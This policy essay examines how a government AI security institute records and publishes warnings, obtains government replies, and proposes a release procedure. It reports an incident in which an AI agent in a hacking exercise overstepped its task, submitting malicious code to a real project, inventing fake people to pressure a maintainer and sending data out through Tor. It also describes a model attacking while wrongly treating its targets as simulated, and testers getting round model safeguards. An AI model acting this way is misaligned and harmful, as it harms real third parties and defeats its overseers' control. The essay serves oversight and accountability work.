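Hindsight distorts how people judge past warnings. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. Ministers who ignored a 10 percent warning may likewise remember the event as unforeseeable, while critics may insist that everybody knew it was coming. A dated copy of the warning that nobody can alter shows what the unit wrote.

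The unit should keep the same kind of record for dangers it considered but decided not to warn about, including the probability it gave each one. Otherwise an evaluator can count its false alarms but not its misses, and the unit will learn that it is safer not to warn.

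## Publishing the warning and getting an answer

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the two directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. On Monday Burnham read its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees, and the government put the letter online that afternoon. Few official warnings become public that quickly, and this one did because the prime minister wanted it published.

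### The letter and its argument

Self (2026), in *Burnham*, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quote enough of the letter to follow the argument:

1. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development.
2. The prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, has therefore come much closer in recent months.
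3. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.
4. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once the acceleration is under way.

The directors said they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

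The evidence includes AISI's measurements of AI's hacking ability. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. After a year, tasks are 2.8 times as long if their length doubles every eight months and 5.3 times as long if it doubles every five.

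These figures show that AI's hacking ability is improving faster than before. They don't show that AI is speeding up AI research, because more computing power or better training could also explain the acceleration. Evidence that AI is speeding up research has to come mostly from inside the companies. METR, the Californian evaluator, had published its redacted assessment of Anthropic earlier in November.

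The directors were honest about their uncertainty, but their conclusion gives no date or probability, so nobody will be able to judge whether it was right. The fourth step of their argument, that clear evidence will arrive late, adds to the difficulty. It is probably correct and is a good reason not to wait for proof, but it also makes a quiet year only weak evidence against the warning. A minister could fairly have asked the directors which measurement, such as a return to an eight-month doubling time, would make them less worried.

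### What followed

Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Under these, people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check the developers, and AI should stay out of the hands of "bad actors". He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office, AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and other countries will be able to use its expertise.

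Other measures followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. The government will also amend a cybersecurity bill to commit to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

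Most of the measures with early dates concern cyberattacks. The letter was mainly about AI systems that improve themselves, and the government responded to that mostly with diplomacy. The leaders' summit that is supposed to agree the compact is in November 2027. If AISI's latest trend continues, AI will by then be able to complete hacking tasks at least five times as long as today's. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the summit. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them independent testing by AISI, but he did not announce a law to compel them.

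Burnham told MPs that it was not "all doom", but in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) called the letter ominous. A caption noted that Burnham's government had otherwise been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe, so the letter did count against government policy to some extent. But Burnham had pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks the day before the letter was dated, and the letter supported the plan he presented on Monday. It was therefore an easier test than a warning that spoiled a minister's announcement would have been.

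### If the prime minister had wanted it kept private

AISI posted the letter on its own website because Burnham asked it to. Its directors work inside government, and the civil service code forbids officials from disclosing government information without authority, so they could not properly have published the letter if Burnham had said nothing.

An outsider could have requested the warning under the Freedom of Information Act, but only by guessing that it existed. The government normally has 20 working days to answer such a request. It can refuse if releasing the information would harm national security or the information concerns policy that ministers are still working out. The requester can appeal a refusal, but that can take many months. The report on Exercise Alice, the 2016 rehearsal for a coronavirus outbreak, took five years to become public.

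Much of the evidence would have come out anyway, since AISI publishes some of its research. But the public would not have known that the people who run the government's AI tests thought the trend was dangerous. A member of parliament who asked whether AISI was worried might have received a vague but truthful answer.

The American center, CAISI, has a much weaker record on publication because it has stopped releasing its research. Not all developers seem to want this. ABC News reports that by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. President Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

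One serious argument for keeping such letters private is that officials give franker advice when they don't expect to read it in a newspaper. If every letter to a prime minister became public, the directors of AISI might telephone instead and leave no record. A reasonable compromise is for the government to publish findings, such as test results, trends and estimates of risk, while policy advice, such as a recommendation to confront a particular company, could stay private. The published extracts of the November letter are nearly all findings.

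### AISI and Parliament

Parliament has had more trouble getting AISI's attention. AISI left a July meeting request from Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee unconfirmed for almost two months. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. He asked for a new date by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan.

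There may be an innocent explanation, since AISI was dealing with a serious incident in its own laboratory from late July. It gave evidence to MPs in October, but no rule set a deadline, and a body that works for ministers will naturally answer them first.

Ministers' promises to keep Parliament informed have been just as loose. As science secretary, Kyle told members in *Letter AI Security Institute* that he would continue to update both Houses on AISI's work "as it progresses". Without a date, nobody can say whether a minister has broken such a promise. Chi Onwurah did better as chair of the science committee. In the September letter about the break-in at Hugging Face, published by UK Parliament, she asked Narayan for answers by 18 September and told him that both letters would become public. Everyone could then have seen a late or empty answer. AISI could adopt the same practice for all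 committee requests and, within ten working days, offer a date on which Parliament is sitting.

### Findings that developers dislike

On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Testers ran the model through hacking exercises with OpenAI's cyber misuse filters turned off. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real website was at risk. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI named the model in the headline and published a testing report with the details.

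The timing makes this more impressive. The White House was asking American companies to withhold new models, so AISI needed the company's goodwill when it published its unwelcome finding.

Ministers' press officers can soften a finding without changing the report. AISI's first survey of trends in advanced AI reported that its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged this in half a sentence and finished the sentence with "huge strides are being made". The claim of progress had a basis, because finding a general way round a model's safety rules had taken testers minutes in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly 40 times as long. But a criminal could also spend several hours on it. A journalist who read only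 the press release would probably have written about the progress.

The order of release matters for the same reason. On 30 November the prime minister's office published its news release at 3.14 pm and the letter at 3.24 pm. The ten-minute gap did no harm, because Burnham was if anything amplifying the warning. But a government that wanted to play down a finding could use a day's gap to get its version into the headlines first.

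### AISI's report on its own incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent trying to solve a hacking exercise had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Staff ended the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

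They then checked all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and was frank about its own mistakes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved, and had not set up live monitoring of the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

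AISI told the people who could be hurt before it told the public. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to clean up what the agent had left behind. It also contacted others affected. It did all this within a week, whereas some developers have taken months to disclose their agents' misbehaviour.

Still, AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because the maintainer had seen the code and GitHub had records of the fake accounts. A harder test would be a mistake that nobody outside the institute could notice.

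On 23 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which examined the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advised evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

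The August report had already admitted AISI's errors in detail, and Anthropic carried out its own analysis. This makes it less convincing to argue, as a sceptic might, that AISI was shifting the blame from its own laboratory to Anthropic. AISI also announced in August that it intended to ask METR for an independent review. A unit that investigates itself should announce the scope and publication date of such a review, because otherwise the review could be dropped without anyone noticing.

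### Four ways to release a report

| Rule | Who controls the timing | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial approval | The minister | Reports of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee | The minister can wait until after a vote |
| Simultaneous release to client and public | The unit | UK official statistics from the Office for National Statistics since 2017 | Ministers have no time to prepare a response |
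| Fixed publication dates | A calendar set in advance | The monthly US jobs report | Too slow for an urgent danger |
| Public summary with a classified annex | The unit, with the security agencies | The US intelligence estimate on Iraq in 2002 | The summary can be more confident than the full text |

The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees Britain's spies, and the prime minister can remove sensitive material from its reports after consulting it. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia. He had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved in November for a general election, and he cleared it the day after the vote. The report was published in July 2020, once Parliament had a new committee. The government said that the checks normally took this long. The report criticised ministers for failing to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum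 on leaving the EU. Voters might have wanted to know this before the election, but the delay kept the report from them without Johnson having to veto anything.

The US Office of Technology Assessment also needed its board's approval for full reports, but the two parties shared that power equally, which is much better than leaving the decision to one politician with a stake in the finding.

Releasing a warning to ministers and the public at the same time prevents officials from holding it back. Until July 2017, British ministers and selected officials saw the Office for National Statistics' figures up to 24 hours early. The head of the office ended this early access amid suspicions that some people were trading on leaked numbers. Ministers now respond to inflation figures without a day's notice, and they manage. An AI finding can be harder to understand than an inflation rate, so a few hours'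 notice would be fair, as long as the unit has already fixed the publication time.

Fixed publication dates make a missing report easy to notice, as with the US jobs figures, but they cause delay. AISI could not sensibly have held news of its July incident for a quarterly bulletin. The best arrangement is probably a fixed calendar for ordinary findings and a faster route for emergencies.

A classified annex is often unavoidable, but the public must then rely on whoever writes the summary, as the Iraq estimate showed. Members of parliament from several parties who can see both versions should check the summary before it is published.

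### When secrecy is justified

Publishing too much can help an attacker. AISI can report that a chatbot gave its testers a recipe for anthrax without printing the questions that produced it. Software security has a useful convention for flaws that someone can fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the maker has finished. This deadline protects users and prevents the maker from hiding the problem forever.

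Bad news also moves markets. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after its new chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. A government test showing that a model was unsafe could do at least as much damage, and anyone who saw the result early could profit by trading on it. This is a reason to publish to everyone at once, before the stock market opens, and to give few people early access. Units also have to secure their websites. In November 2025 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility accidentally published its forecast online before the chancellor had delivered the budget speech, and its chair resigned within a week.

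A warning can cause the harm it describes. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued to withdraw their savings until the government guaranteed their deposits. If an AI unit found that attackers could empty accounts at a particular bank, it should tell the bank and the regulators first and give them time to repair the fault. But the Northern Rock story came from a leak, so officials who delay an announcement need the remedy ready in case the news gets out.

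None of these reasons justifies delaying a warning to avoid embarrassment. The unit should delay publication only while somebody is using the time to reduce the harm.

### Duties to reply

A duty to reply obliges a government to answer a unit's report in public by a set date. One of the best-known examples is the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, which requires the Climate Change Committee to give Parliament a progress report by 30 June each year and the government to answer its points by 15 October. In 2024 an election delayed the report until July, and the government did not reply until December. Because the law sets dates, anyone could see the delay.

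The response deadlines have not guaranteed action, because a government can reply to every point on time and accept most of them "in principle" but change very little. In 2021 the committee judged that the government had fully carried out only 11 of the committee's 92 recommendations from the year before, although it had made some progress on most of them.

Other parts of the same Act have been more effective. Ministers have to publish their reasons if they set a carbon budget (a five-year limit on emissions) at a different level from the one the committee recommends, and they have generally followed its recommendation. They also have to show Parliament how they will meet the budgets. Campaigners took the government to court over this, and the High Court ruled against its climate plans in 2022 and 2024. Judges can decide whether a plan contains what the law requires more easily than whether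 a polite reply is good enough.

US transport safety offers a way to deal with polite replies. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must explain any refusal. The board then publicly grades the response as acceptable or unacceptable. This process can't force a government to act. The board had called since about 1970 for systems that stop a train automatically before a collision, but Congress made them compulsory only in 2008, after a crash at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The board's long record of recommendations did give Congress a ready solution.

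Under the EU's AI Act, experts on a scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a concrete risk, or about a model they suspect meets the conditions for the stricter rules on the most capable models. The alert must give facts and reasons and name a contact at the developer. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model, and must tell a board of national representatives about any measures it takes.

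A qualified alert can therefore lead to an inspection, unlike a climate report. But the Act uses the word "may", so the Commission can decide to do nothing, and it doesn't have to publish the alert or explain itself to the public. By early December, four months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, no qualified alert seems to have become public, and outsiders can't tell whether the panel has seen nothing alarming or has sent alerts that the Commission didn't publish. The Commission could fix this by publishing the number of alerts twice a year and the text of each within, say, 90 days.

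The British government by convention answers select committee reports within two months, but it has no such obligation to AISI. Burnham answered the November letter in a day, though he did not have to. A duty to reply would have required him to answer each point separately, including how the government would know in time that a sharp acceleration had started.

### A release procedure

The following procedure assumes a unit inside or close to government, like AISI. The periods are suggestions.

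1. *Record the finding.* The testers sign and date it. The unit sends a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, to the parliamentary library. Twice a year the library publishes how many findings it has on record and how many are public.
2. *Warn the people at risk.* On the same day the unit tells anyone who could be hurt or could fix the problem, such as the developer, the victims or the National Cyber Security Centre.
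3. *Separate the advice.* Recommendations to ministers go into a different document, which can stay confidential. Results and estimates of risk do not.
4. *Invite corrections.* The developer and the departments concerned have ten working days to point out errors and ask for cuts, always in writing. The unit decides. It prints any objection that it rejects next to the finding, unless the objection is itself secret.
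5. *Mark the cuts.* Each cut carries its reason and the date, at most 90 days away, when the unit will review it. A few security-cleared members of parliament from different parties receive the full text.
6. *Publish on a fixed day.* Findings come out on the first Tuesday of each month at 7 am. Ministers see the final text on Monday evening and can't change it. The unit writes its own press release and puts the most worrying result in the first paragraph.
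7. *Keep a fast route.* The director can publish an urgent warning at any time. A minister can delay any publication only for national security or to let someone repair a fault, and only for 30 days at a time. The minister gives the reasons in writing to the members who receive the full text.
8. *Reply within 60 days.* For each finding, the government publishes whether it accepts it, what it will do, who is responsible, how much it will spend and by when. If it rejects a finding, it explains what evidence would change its mind.
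9. *Grade the reply.* The unit publicly rates each answer as adequate or inadequate within a month, and a committee questions the minister about the inadequate ones. A year later the unit reports which promises the government has kept.

Under this procedure, AISI's directors could have published the 29 November letter by the fast route without asking Burnham, and the government would have had to reply in full by 29 January 2027.

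Ministers may object that the procedure takes away their control over their own department's news. It does, but they keep a say over when anything truly dangerous is published. The extra work is a more practical problem, because nine steps are too many for a minor result. The unit should use the full procedure only for findings that could change a decision, and the cleared members should be able to check how it decides which findings qualify.

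### Signs that the procedure is failing

A committee can check most of these each year without seeing a single secret:

- The time between signing a finding and publishing it gets longer, or the number on record grows faster than the number in public.
- Ministers keep renewing the same 30-day delay, or most delays end just after an election, a summit or a budget.
- The government accepts nearly every finding and misses most of its own deadlines.
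- Press releases begin with progress and mention the danger further down.
- The number of written warnings falls while the number of private briefings rises.
- Requests from committees wait for weeks, although ministers get an answer the same day.
- The unit publishes bad news about companies but none about the government's own use of AI.

The last sign can have an innocent cause, such as improvements in the government's systems, but the committee can calculate how likely it is to arise by chance. Suppose a quarter of the unit's findings in past years concerned government programmes, and none of this year's 20 findings does. If nothing had changed, the probability of that would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. The committee should then ask the director whether the unit has stopped testing those programmes or stopped publishing the results.
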